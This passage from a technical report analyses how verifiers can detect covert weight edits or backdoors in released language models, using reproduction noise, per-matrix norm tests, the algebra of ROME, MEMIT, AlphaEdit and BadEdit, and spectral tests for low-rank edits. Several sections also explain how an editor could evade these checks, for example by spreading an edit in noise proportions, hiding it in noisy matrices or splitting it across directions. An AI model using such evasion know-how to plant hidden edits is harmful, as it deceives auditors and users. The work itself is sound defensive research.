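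The spread is wider when the verifier has to use a limit set from other models. Across the twelve post-trained models of Chang and colleagues, honest distances ran from 7.43 to 10.31. With a limit of 10.31, the least noisy model could still pass with an unrelated edit of norm 7.15, almost as large as its noise.

The same arithmetic shows that a proof-of-learning tolerance gives little protection against edits when it is applied to a complete run. Suppose honest repetition gives a distance of 0.955 and the verifier sets the tolerance δ just below 1. An unrelated edit then passes if its size is at most about √(1 − 0.955²) ≈ 0.30, which is 30% of the distance between two independently trained models.

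The size of an edit at a given percentage of the noise depends on what the verifier repeated. After repeated pretraining of the 1-billion-parameter model, the noise was 1.34 times the norm of the weights, so an edit at 10% of the noise would be 13% of the weights, as large as the largest complete fine-tuning update Altaf measured. A developer could therefore fine-tune the model heavily without disclosing it and change the norm of the total weight difference by only half a percent. In the OLMo 2 comparison, the noise was about 0.4% of the weights, so an edit at 10% of the noise would be 0.04% of the weights.

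Averaging more reproductions helps only a little. Suppose that every honest run ends a distance s from a common average, in unrelated directions. The difference between two runs then has norm √2 × s, and the difference between the release and the average of m reproductions has norm s√(1 + 1/m). This never falls below s, however many reproductions the verifier makes, because the release contains its own noise. An edit with 10% of the norm of the noise between two runs therefore rises to at most 14% of the noise when the verifier compares the release with an average.

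The comparisons so far used runs known to be honest. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works without knowing which runs are honest. A client sends the same stretch of training to several cloud providers and measures the distance between each pair of returned models. Honest models should all be about equally far apart, so the client finds the tightest cluster of distances and tests whether a given provider's distances fit that cluster. When half of the providers planted backdoors of their own, the method correctly identified 99.6% of them.

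That success depended on measuring behaviour, mainly by comparing how the models' answers change when parts of an image are masked. The same researchers also tried the cosine distance between the models' weights, which gives the same information as the norm of the difference when the weights have equal length. An attacker who knew the method could defeat this weight-based version by keeping the weights close to those of a clean model while training the backdoor.

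### The layer-profile test

Unlike the total norm, the layer profile shows where the difference lies. Suppose a language model has 32 layers with seven matrices each, 224 in all, and for now that every matrix has the same amount of noise. Squared norms also add across matrices, so each matrix has 1/√224, or 6.7%, of the total noise norm.

If the developer puts an edit with 10% of the total noise norm into a single matrix, the edit is 1.5 times as large as the noise in that matrix. It raises the norm of the matrix's weight difference by a factor of √(1 + 1.5²) = 1.8, and the matrix's share of the total squared norm rises from 0.45% to 1.4%. The total norm still rises by only half a percent.

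If the developer divides the edit equally among k of M equally noisy matrices, the norm of each edited matrix grows by a factor of

√(1 + ε² M/k).

| Matrices edited | Edit as a multiple of the local noise | Rise in the norm of each edited matrix | Rise in the total norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 80% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 224 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The gain comes entirely from the ratio M/k. It is largest for a ROME-style one-fact edit, which changes a single matrix. There may be no gain for a fine-tuned backdoor that changes every matrix. If the edit is spread across the matrices in the same proportions as the noise, the layer profile is the same as it would be without the edit, however large the edit is. The verifier therefore needs the total norm too.

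### Correcting for 224 tests

Testing 224 matrices separately also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, an honest release has an 89% chance of failing at least one test.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. *Proof-of-Learning* calls for it in its layer-by-layer test of the starting weights, but only when those weights are not independent across layers. Independent tests need a correction too, as the 89% shows.

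To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, each of the 224 tests gets a rate of 0.0045%. If honest norms follow a bell curve, the limit for each test is then 3.9 standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.3 if there were only one test. If the norm of each matrix also varies by 6% between honest pairs, as the total did for Srivastava and colleagues, the limit for one matrix is 25% above its average. An edit reaches that limit on average when its norm is 75% of the noise in that matrix. The limit for the total norm is 15% above its average, and an edit reaches it on average at 56% of the total noise.

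An edit reaches the 25% limit at 5% of the total noise if it sits in one matrix, 11% if it is divided among five, and 75% if it covers all 224. Even after the correction, the layer profile is therefore about eleven times as sensitive as the total to an edit in one matrix, but it is less sensitive than the total to an edit spread over all of them. The 10% edit in the table is easy to see in one matrix, but divided among five it raises each norm by 20%, which is below the limit. The verifier would notice it only if the honest noise also happened to be high in one of those five.

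If repeating pretraining produces noise in each matrix of 1.34 times that matrix's norm, an edit at the limit of 75% of the local noise is as large as the matrix itself. Such an edit would amount to replacing the matrix, so comparing norms is close to useless after repeated pretraining. With the noise from repeating the OLMo 2 post-training stage, the same limit corresponds to an edit of only about 0.3% of the matrix's norm.

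A limit at 3.9 standard deviations also requires knowing how honest norms behave far from their average, and a few honest pairs can't show that. A test can avoid assuming a bell curve by dividing each matrix's norm by its usual honest value, taking the largest of the 224 ratios for each honest pair, and comparing the release's largest ratio with those. This accounts for the number of matrices and any dependence between them. But with 9 independent honest pairs, the lowest false-alarm rate it can support is 10%, and a rate of 1% requires 99 pairs. Nobody will produce 99 pairs for a repeated pretraining that takes 745 GPU-hours per run.

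Checks on short intervals don't have this problem, because a single run contains many intervals. Su and colleagues set limits on gradient differences from the first 100 steps of honest training and applied them to the next 1,000. When they reused limits in other settings, an average of 0.055% of honest steps were rejected. The highest rate was 1.1% (11 of 1,000 steps), when they applied limits set on a mathematics dataset to a dataset of general instructions. A verifier with only finished models cannot use limits from short intervals, because noise over a short interval differs from noise over a whole run.

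### Absolute or relative norms

So far we have compared each matrix's norm with the absolute norm of the same matrix in honest pairs. Whether this comparison is right depends on why honest norms vary.

If the entries of N were n independent random numbers of fixed spread, its norm would vary by only about 1/√(2n), which is 0.015% for the smaller model of Srivastava and colleagues, with 23 million parameters. The observed variation is 6%, about 400 times as much, so the entries do not vary independently around a fixed scale. The simplest explanation is that some pairs of runs drift further apart than others, which makes the noise larger in much of the model at once.

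If that is right, a verifier can remove much of the variation. The verifier divides each matrix's norm in D by that matrix's usual norm in honest pairs, then divides each ratio by the median ratio over all the matrices. If a release drifted further than usual, all its ratios are high, and dividing by the median removes the shared increase. An edit to one or five matrices barely changes the median, so it remains visible. If this correction reduced the spread of the ratios from 6% to 1%, the limit for a single matrix would drop from 25% to 4% above its average, and the smallest visible edit would drop from 75% to 28% of the local noise. But it is not known how much of the variation the matrices share.

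Dividing by the median is safer than dividing by the total. Shares of a total must add up to 1, so a very large edit in one matrix lowers the share of every other matrix and makes unedited ones look unusual.

Another option is to divide the norm of the difference by the norm of the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a check like this that repeats fine-tuning block by block and compares each block's relative error with a threshold based on the number format. Dividing this way puts matrices of different sizes on one scale and needs no honest pairs, but it assumes that noise is proportional to the denominator. That may be true for the rounding error of one short computation, but it is much less likely after a full training run.

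### Grouping the matrices

The verifier can also test matrices in groups. Grouping the 224 matrices by layer gives 32 groups, and grouping by type (all the query matrices, all the down projections, and so on) gives seven. If a group includes matrices that the edit didn't change, their noise dilutes the edit. The 10% edit in one matrix, which raised that matrix's norm by 80%, raises its layer's norm by 15% and its type's by 3.4%.

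Grouping matrices makes an edit easier to detect when the group matches the matrices that were edited. Suppose the five edited matrices are the down projections of five neighbouring layers, and each one's norm rises by 20%. Their combined norm also rises by 20%. If the five norms vary independently across honest reproductions, the standard deviation of the combined norm is under 3%, compared with 6% for a single matrix, so a 20% rise is about seven standard deviations. If they vary together, combining them doesn't help, but dividing by the median does.

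A 32-layer model has only 28 sets of five neighbouring down projections, but there are about 4.5 billion ways to choose any five of its 224 matrices. A search through all of those will always find a set that looks suspicious, so the verifier should fix the groups in advance, using what is known about where editing methods act. Adding a few sensible groupings raises the limit only slightly. Testing the 32 layers, the seven matrix types and the total as well as the 224 matrices makes 264 tests, and raises the limit from 3.92 to 3.96 standard deviations.

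### When honest noise is uneven

The arithmetic assumed equal noise in every matrix for simplicity, but real models are unlikely to have it. Srivastava and colleagues measured how far the results of single operations diverge between GPU types to decide which rounding choices the trainer had to log. Convolutions, which involve many multiplications and additions, diverged most, linear layers less, and normalization layers hardly at all. These measurements cover the outputs of single operations rather than trained weights, but they show that rounding noise enters some parts of a network more than others.

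In the run by Chang and colleagues, the only tensors that still matched after the first training step were normalization weights in the last layers, which also fits this pattern. This is possibly because training computes gradients from the last layer back to the first, so the gradients for early layers go through more operations and accumulate more rounding differences. If the pattern lasted, the first layers would be noisier than the last, but a hundred or a hundred thousand more steps could easily change it.

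A verifier who assumes that noise is spread evenly across matrices can reject honest releases and miss planted edits. Suppose the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token, carries half of the squared noise, and 223 other matrices share the rest equally. The embedding matrix then has 71% of the total noise norm, and each of the others has 4.7%. With an even spread, every matrix would have 6.7%, so the verifier would find the embedding matrix's noise norm more than ten times too large and reject an honest release. The verifier would also miss an edit at 5% of the total noise norm in one of the other matrices, because the edit raises that matrix's norm by 45% but leaves it only 3% above the expected 6.7%.

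Comparing each matrix only with the same matrix in honest pairs corrects both errors, but an edit is still easier to hide in a noisy matrix. In this example, an edit at 10% of the total noise more than doubles the norm of a low-noise matrix but raises that of the embedding matrix by 1%. A developer who has run a few honest pairs knows which matrices are noisy and can put the edit in one of them, if it works there.

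Normalization weights cause a different problem. They are vectors of perhaps a few thousand entries that all start at one, and in a common 16-bit format neighbouring numbers just above one are 0.0078 apart. Small honest differences are therefore either rounded away or appear as a full step of 0.0078. In some honest pairs, such a vector may not differ at all. Its usual noise is then zero, and dividing by it gives even the smallest honest change an infinite ratio. Setting a minimum value for the denominator prevents this, much as Nguyen and colleagues never let their tolerance fall below 0.0001. The verifier can also pool all the normalization weights into one group, but this makes it harder to tell where in the group a change lies.

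## What a factual edit writes into a weight matrix

The most widely used methods for changing a single fact calculate the edit with a formula, so a verifier can work out what E looks like before seeing any release.

### The down projection as a store of facts

These formulas treat the down projection W of an MLP as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations that enters W, and the value is the output vector Wk. For the Space Needle, the key is the activation vector at the last token of the name. The value is the vector that the MLP adds to the running vector there, and on this view it includes the information that the tower is in Seattle.

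Meng and colleagues arrived at this view through an experiment they call causal tracing. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the subject's name until the right answer lost most of its probability. They then restored selected internal states from an undisturbed run and measured how far that probability recovered. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, raised it by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs at the same token.

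Suppose the keys already in the store are the columns of a matrix K, and their values are the columns of V. The method assumes that training has made W the best fit between them, the matrix that minimises ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ.

The product K Kᵀ is, up to a constant factor, the uncentred covariance matrix C. It measures how strongly the stored keys use each direction. Nobody has a list of a model's stored keys, so editors estimate C by running ordinary text, usually from Wikipedia, through the model. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) point out in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* that a key usually has four times as many entries as the running vector. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so C has an inverse only if the sample contains 6,400 linearly independent keys. Editors normally sample far more than 6,400 keys.

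### Deriving the ROME update

Before changing any weights, ROME computes a key for the subject and a value for the new fact. For the key k, Meng and colleagues average the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random prefixes, so that the edit works in different contexts. For the value v, they adjust the MLP's output at that token by gradient descent until the model predicts the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

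The new matrix Ŵ must turn k into exactly v while disturbing the stored pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v.

This is a least-squares problem with a constraint, and the standard tool is a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ. Setting the derivative of ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk − v) to zero gives

Ŵ C = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ.

The original matrix satisfies W C = V Kᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ kᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of C, which is symmetric, gives

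ΔW = Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

The constraint settles Λ. The change must move the output for k from Wk to v, so ΔW k = v − Wk, and therefore Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The complete update is

ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The denominator is a single number and the numerator is one column times one row, so ΔW has rank exactly one. In GPT-2 XL the edited matrix has about 10 million entries, and nearly all of them may change, but 8,000 numbers (1,600 for the column and 6,400 for the row) determine every change. The planted edit E is ΔW in one down projection and zero everywhere else. When the developer stores the result in a 16-bit format, rounding adds a small irregular error to each entry, so the rank of the difference is no longer exactly one.

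The column is the direction the output has to move, so it depends on the new fact. The row depends only on the subject and on C.

### A two-dimensional example

Let W be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and suppose the store holds two keys, (2, 0) and (0, 1). Then C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The key k = (1, 1) currently gives the output (1, 1), and the editor wants it to give v = (6, 11).

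The output has to move by v − Wk = (5, 10). Dividing the entries of k by 4 and 1 gives C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25. The row is therefore (0.25, 1)/1.25 = (0.2, 0.8), and the update is the column (5, 10) times that row:

```
 ΔW  =   1   4
         2   8
```

This matrix adds (5, 10) when applied to (1, 1), as required. Its rows are both multiples of (1, 4) and its columns are both multiples of (1, 2), so its rank is one.

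C makes the update lean towards the second coordinate, which the stored keys use less. Without C, the row would be (0.5, 0.5). The update would still move k to v, but the squared disturbance to the two stored outputs would be about 156 instead of 100. The protection makes the edit larger: its norm is 9.2 with C and 7.9 without. In general,

‖ΔW‖ = ‖v − Wk‖ × ‖C⁻¹k‖ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

and this is never less than ‖v − Wk‖ / ‖k‖. An editor who wants exactly v for that key cannot make the change to W any smaller than that.

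### Many facts and several layers

MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drop the strict constraint and add the new pairs to the least-squares problem beside the old ones. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the required movements of the output as the columns of R, the solution is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

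R has one column per fact, so the rank of ΔW is at most the number of facts. For a single fact the formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. The update has the same direction as ROME's but is smaller, because MEMIT balances the new fact against the old ones and doesn't force an exact match. In the example, s is 1.25, so the update is 56% the size of ROME's. Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 single edits confined to one layer and found identical overall scores on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

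MEMIT normally divides an edit among several layers. In GPT-J it edits six, starting with the lowest. The first layer supplies one sixth of the required movement, the next supplies one fifth of what remains, and so on, until the last supplies the rest. Each layer adds its output to the same running vector, so the six contributions sum to the whole movement. If the layers are otherwise alike, the change in each matrix has one sixth of the norm of a single-layer edit, and the six changes together have √6/6, or about 41%, of that norm. Splitting the edit therefore makes it harder to detect from either the total norm or the norm of any one matrix.

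AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, restricts the change to directions that the stored keys do not use. They find the eigenvectors of C, keep those whose eigenvalues are close to zero (below 0.01 in their experiments), and build from them a matrix P that projects any vector onto those directions. For a first batch of facts the update is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

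and for one fact this becomes (v − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀPk), which is again a column times a row. In the two-dimensional example the stored keys use both directions, so P would be zero and no edit would be possible. If (2, 0) were the only stored key, P would keep just the second coordinate. The update would then have zeros in its first column and 2.5 and 5 in its second. It would leave the output for (2, 0) untouched and, because the formula also penalises size, move the output for k only half of the way.

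This protection matters to a verifier because it also makes an edited model behave more like the original. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B in successive batches, Fang and colleagues measured how well each method preserved unrelated facts. AlphaEdit scored 68 and MEMIT 52, compared with 89 for the unedited model.

Backdoors can have the same form. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) plants them with a MEMIT-type update computed from 15 examples that contain a trigger and 15 clean counterparts. The update changes one MLP matrix in each of a few consecutive layers. Each example contributes one key, so if each is used once, the change to any matrix has rank at most 30.

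| Method | Rank of the change in each matrix | Layers changed, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1 | 17 in GPT-2 XL; 5 in GPT-J |
| MEMIT | At most the number of facts | 13–17 in GPT-2 XL; 3–8 in GPT-J; 4–8 in Llama3-8B |
| AlphaEdit | At most the number of facts | 4–8 in Llama3-8B |
| BadEdit | At most the number of examples | A few consecutive layers |

The limit on rank stops being useful when an editor changes very many facts. Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT with 10,000 facts, but the down projections of GPT-J have only 4,096 rows, so their rank cannot exceed 4,096 anyway.

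### The layer is a choice

The layers in the table were chosen by causal tracing and trial and error, and the algebra doesn't require them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit has to go where tracing locates the fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly and found that many appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally change. They then used ROME to edit the same facts at nine layers, from the first to the last.

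Their rewrite score measures how much the edit raises the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. It averaged 99% at ROME's usual layer and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Within a layer, the strength of the tracing effect hardly predicted success, and at the usual layer the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

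So a verifier cannot restrict the search to the middle of the model. A developer could put a ROME edit into almost any of GPT-J's 28 down projections and still change the answer, though the rewrite score does not measure how well the edit carries over to rephrased questions or leaves related facts unchanged. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Gupta, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists the layers that several other methods change, and MEND, which trains a second network to produce the edits, changes the last three layers of both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The type of matrix is a better guide than the layer, at least for the methods in the table, which all edit the MLP.

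### How large the edits are

The most useful number for comparing an edit with reproduction noise would be the norm of a single edit divided by the norm of the matrix it changes, but none of these papers reports it. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) comes closest. It plots the norm of each of 5,000 separate ROME edits to GPT-J, but divides each norm by the number of entries in the matrix, so the plot does not show how large the edits are relative to the existing weights.

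Their plot shows how much the size of an update depends on details of the software. Some updates formed a separate cluster with far larger norms than the rest, and these could break the model immediately, leaving it repeating a single word. The cause was a mismatch in the original ROME code, which used the key averaged over prefixes in some parts of the formula and the key from the bare prompt in others. The formula divides by kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive if the same key is used throughout. If the two keys differ, the corresponding product can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous. Gupta and colleagues used the averaged key everywhere in a version they call r-ROME, and the updates were orders of magnitude smaller but worked about as well. A developer who plants an edit with the corrected code can therefore avoid the very large changes that the original code sometimes produced.

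A different experiment gives a rough lower bound on the edit's relative size. Youssef and colleagues split ROME-edited matrices into their singular directions and compared the strongest one with the update. In GPT-2 XL the two were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.98, which suggests that the edit was stronger than any direction already in the matrix. In a random matrix of the same shape, 1,600 by 6,400, the largest singular value is about 4% of the norm, and in trained matrices the share is probably larger. A single ROME edit in GPT-2 XL would then have a norm at least about 4% as large as that of the matrix it changes.

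If noise in this matrix were similar to the 0.4% estimated for repeated post-training of OLMo 2, an edit of that size would be about ten times the noise, and a norm test on the matrix would detect it easily. After repeated pretraining, where the noise is 134% of the weights, the same edit would have only 3% of the noise's norm and would increase the norm of the matrix's weight difference by less than 0.05%. The edit may also be relatively weaker in newer models. The cosine with the strongest direction was 0.77 in GPT-J but only 0.20 in Llama3-8B, where the values for the second to fourth directions were higher.

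In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. MEMIT increased the norms of the edited matrices to more than 10 times their original values, and AlphaEdit increased them to about twice their original values. The norms of the matrices in the layers before and after them did not change.

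These totals set a minimum for the average size of an edit. If a matrix's norm grows from 1 to 10, the norms of the changes must add up to at least 9, or an average of 0.09% of the original norm per fact if every change points the same way. If the changes are unrelated to one another and to the original weights, their squares add up instead, and the average is 10% per fact. For AlphaEdit, the same calculations give 0.01% and 1.7%. Edits late in such a series may be larger than the first one, so these averages could overstate the change needed to plant a single fact. At the low end, one AlphaEdit fact in one matrix would be far below even the noise from repeating post-training.

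A rise in the norm does not by itself indicate editing. Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that weight norms also rose when Llama-2 7B went through continued pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA fine-tuning. In those cases the norms of the attention and MLP matrices rose together, whereas editing raises the norms of only a few matrices. A single edit is hard to detect from the norm, because an edit with 4% of the matrix's norm, if unrelated to the existing weights, raises that norm by only 0.08%.

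An editor can also limit the growth in norm. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the change to MEMIT's formula and stopped the search for v as soon as the new answer became the most likely one. Without early stopping, MEMIT made Llama3-8B give edited facts an average probability of 0.77, compared with 0.49 for facts the model had learned in training. Early stopping alone lowered the average for edited facts to 0.41. The combined method, ENCORE, limited the growth in norm over 10,000 edits, and the model kept its scores on general tests. The aim was to avoid damaging the model, but the results also mean that published edit sizes reflect the method used and are not the minimum needed to change a fact.

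### Reading the edit back out of the weights

The row of a ROME update is C⁻¹k, so multiplying ΔW by C turns it back into a multiple of the key. In the two-dimensional example,

```
 ΔW · C  =   4   4
             8   8
```

and every row is now a multiple of the edited key (1, 1). The multiplication matters. The rows of ΔW itself are multiples of (1, 4), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the stored key (0, 1) and only 0.86 with the key that the editor used.

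Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that, for MEMIT, the rows of ΔW·C are combinations of the edited keys, however many facts the edit contains. To identify the edited subjects, they take the rank of ΔW as the number of facts, n, then compute ΔW·C and keep the n strongest directions of its rows. They put each candidate name into a generic sentence, read off its key in the unedited model, and calculate what share of the key's length lies in those directions. They then pick the n names with the largest shares. This works without the original prompt because the key at the end of a name depends mostly on the name, not the sentence around it.

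On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the method found 99% to 100% of the subjects in a standard set of counterfactual edits, in batches of 10 to 100 facts, for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For AlphaEdit, the scoring also accounts for the projection P. On GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method found 93% to 100%. The weight difference contains information that is hard to recover from outputs. When the team compared only the models' outputs before and after the edit, recall on the Llama model fell to 68% for MEMIT and 45% for AlphaEdit at 100 facts.

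The method needs the weights from before and after the edit, an estimate of C, and a candidate list that includes the true subjects. C is the easiest to get, since 100 text samples were enough for MEMIT and 10 for AlphaEdit. Once the subjects are known, Sun and colleagues look for the prompts that the edit made the model much more certain about. For batches of 100 MEMIT edits to the same Llama model, the full method put the pre-edit answer among its top 20 guesses in 74% of cases. Sun and colleagues also show that an editor can obscure the trace in the row space.

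Youssef and colleagues identify the new answer without the weights from before the edit. They give the model a fixed, meaningless input and train one of its layers so that the output names the object written into the edited matrix. They train on 600 matrices that they edited themselves. On new edits, the method named the right object in 91% to 99% of cases for ROME and 89% to nearly 100% for r-ROME. Of the four models tested, GPT-2 XL was the easiest and Qwen2.5-7B the hardest. For kinds of fact absent from training, accuracy was between 85% and nearly 100%.

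They can also undo an edit without knowing what it was, by deleting the strongest singular directions of the edited matrix. In GPT-2 XL, deleting only the strongest direction restored the original next token for 87% of 310 ROME edits, and deleting 11 restored it for 94%. In Llama3-8B, deleting one direction restored it for 5% of edits, and deleting 15 restored it for 80%. The rate also reached 80% in GPT-J but never exceeded 63% in Qwen2.5-7B.

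The results for AlphaEdit are much worse. The method for naming the object was right in fewer than 3% of cases. Undoing the edits required deleting 475 directions in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama3-8B, where that is more than half the directions in the matrix. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the projection, which makes the edit less prominent in the edited matrix. Yet Sun and colleagues recovered 99% of the subjects of AlphaEdit edits on a closely related model. The results probably differ mostly because of the subtraction. A weak rank-one change is hard to pick out from everything else in the edited matrix, but subtracting an exact copy of the original leaves only the change.

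Youssef and colleagues also looked for signs that a matrix had been edited. The update is a rank-one matrix, so each of its rows is a positive or negative multiple of the same vector. In the GPT models, more than 80% of these rows pointed the same way, so adding the update made the rows of the edited matrix noticeably more alike. Their average similarity rose as much as 175-fold in GPT-2 XL, and the edited layer was easy to pick out. In Llama3-8B, edited with the same method, the update's rows split about evenly between the two directions and the similarity did not rise significantly, so this test can miss an edit in some models.

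None of these studies added reproduction noise. Sun and colleagues subtract the exact weights the editor started from. If the difference included N, their procedure would fail at the first step, which infers the number of facts from the rank. They tested robustness to errors in C, but not to errors in the weight difference.

In the experiments without the original weights, the edit has to stand out from a full trained matrix, which is in one way closer to the verifier's position. After repeated pretraining, subtracting the reproduction from the released matrix removes little of that matrix and adds most of another one. The verifier may then see a ROME edit more clearly in the released matrix than in the difference, and could use the reproduction as an example of an unedited matrix.

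## Finding a low-rank edit beneath the noise

A rank-one edit puts all its strength into one direction, while unstructured noise spreads over thousands. A verifier can therefore find an edit that barely changes the norm of the weight difference by splitting the difference into its singular directions. Random-matrix theory gives the smallest edit strength this method can detect if the noise entries are independent and have the same spread. Honest reproduction noise probably meets neither condition, so this threshold is a best case.

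### When an edit produces an outlier

Let the noise N be an m-by-n matrix of independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the matrix is large, its norm is close to σ√(mn), but its largest singular value is only about

σ(√m + √n).

This value is the noise edge. The other singular values form a continuous bulk below it, with a shape known as the Marchenko–Pastur law. Now add a rank-one edit of strength θ, which is both its norm and its only singular value. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that the largest singular value of the sum stays at the noise edge as long as θ is at most

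σ(mn)^¼.

Above that threshold it leaves the bulk and settles at

√((θ² + mσ²)(θ² + nσ²)) / θ.

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with σ = 1, the noise has norm 4,096 and the edge of its singular values is at 128. An edit produces an outlier once its strength exceeds the threshold of 64, which is half the edge and 1.6% of the noise norm. An edit of strength 128 produces an outlier at 160, well clear of the edge, but raises the total norm by only 0.05%.

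Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, first found the transition in a related problem, where random data varies more in one direction than in the rest. With as many samples as variables, that direction stands out in the sample only if its true variance is more than twice that of the others. They proved this for complex Gaussian data and conjectured the same critical value for real data.

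In ideal noise, the largest singular value of a matrix this size also varies by only about 0.2 from one noise matrix to the next. For a model with 224 such matrices, a limit of about 128.7 on that value would keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%. An edit would reach the limit at a strength of 71, or 1.7% of the noise, compared with the 75% that the norm test needed on a single matrix.

### Why there is a threshold

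Baik and colleagues wrote of their critical value that they did "not have an intuitive reason yet". For a square matrix, the formula suggests one, because the outlier's position simplifies to

θ + nσ²/θ.

The largest singular value of D is the largest value of xᵀDy over vectors x and y of length one. Choosing the edit's column and row directions for x and y gives about θ. Tilting them slightly towards parts of the noise that line up with them gives more, and the second term is that gain. For θ = 128 it adds 32. The gain is larger for a weaker edit, but the total still falls, and at θ = 64 it is 128, the same as for noise without any edit. Below that strength, the best x and y depend almost entirely on the noise.

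The gain depends on how many strong directions the noise has. Ordinary noise has only a few, because its singular values thin out towards the edge. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also worked out the opposite extreme, a random rotation matrix, whose singular values all equal one. Every direction is then equally strong, and any edit, however weak, produces an outlier.

### Larger matrices and divided edits

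The threshold divided by the norm of the noise is 1/(mn)^¼, so an edit of a given relative size is easier to find in a larger matrix. The down projections of Llama3-8B have 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. With σ = 1, the noise norm is 7,663, the edge is at 184 and the threshold is 87.5, or 1.1% of the noise norm.

That is low enough that some of the smallest factual edits could be detectable. The lowest estimate for one AlphaEdit fact in this model was 0.01% of the matrix's norm, compared with noise of perhaps 0.4% after repeated post-training. At 2.5% of the noise, this edit would raise the norm of the difference by only 0.03%, but it would produce an outlier at about 238, some 30% above the edge. The developer would have to make the edit before rounding the weights to 16 bits, because most of a change that small would be lost if it were added to weights already rounded.

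Splitting an edit over several directions makes it harder to find. If an edit of norm 128 consists of ten equally strong directions, each has strength 128/√10, or about 40, which is below the threshold in both matrices. With 100 directions, each has strength 12.8. For every direction to reach the threshold, the total norm has to grow with the square root of the number of directions.

| Equal directions | Strength of each in an edit of norm 128 | Norm needed for outliers, 4,096 × 4,096 | Norm needed for outliers, 4,096 × 14,336 |
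|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 64 (1.6% of noise) | 87.5 (1.1%) |
| 10 | 40 | 202 (4.9%) | 277 (3.6%) |
| 100 | 12.8 | 640 (16%) | 875 (11%) |

Even when an edit is spread over 100 directions, the spectral test can detect it at a much smaller size than the norm test can. The formula assumes that the number of directions is small compared with the matrix's dimensions, so it does not cover high-rank edits.

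MEMIT instead divides a single fact among several layers. In Llama3-8B, each of five down projections gets about a fifth of the change, so the same edit made in one layer would need a strength of about 440 for each part to reach the required 87.5. But the five parts push the running vector in nearly the same direction, so the verifier can place the five difference matrices side by side and decompose them as one matrix with 71,680 columns. The parts then form a single rank-one edit √5 times as strong as each part, while the threshold rises only by a factor of 5^¼. If the five matrices are equally noisy, the strength needed in each drops from 87.5 to about 59.

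### The test in practice

The verifier subtracts the reproduction from the release, computes the singular values of each matrix of the difference, and compares the largest few with those of the same matrix in honest pairs. As with the norms, dividing these values by the median removes differences in overall scale, and a low-rank edit barely changes the median singular value. For a square matrix of ideal noise, the ratio of the largest singular value to the median is about 2.5, and the edit of strength 128 raises it to 3.1.

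*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) uses the median in this way to estimate σ for the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model. The method keeps the strong directions of each update and deletes the rest, with the aim of repairing abilities that fine-tuning damaged. Processing a whole model of 3 or 4 billion parameters takes at most three minutes on one A100 GPU, and the estimate for a model with a trillion parameters is hours.

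But their cut-off would be too strict for a verifier. It minimises the error in reconstructing a low-rank matrix, and for a square matrix it is 4/√3 × σ√n, or 148 in the example. An edit needs a strength of 111 to produce an outlier above this cut-off, so the verifier would ignore the outliers from edits with strengths between 64 and 111.

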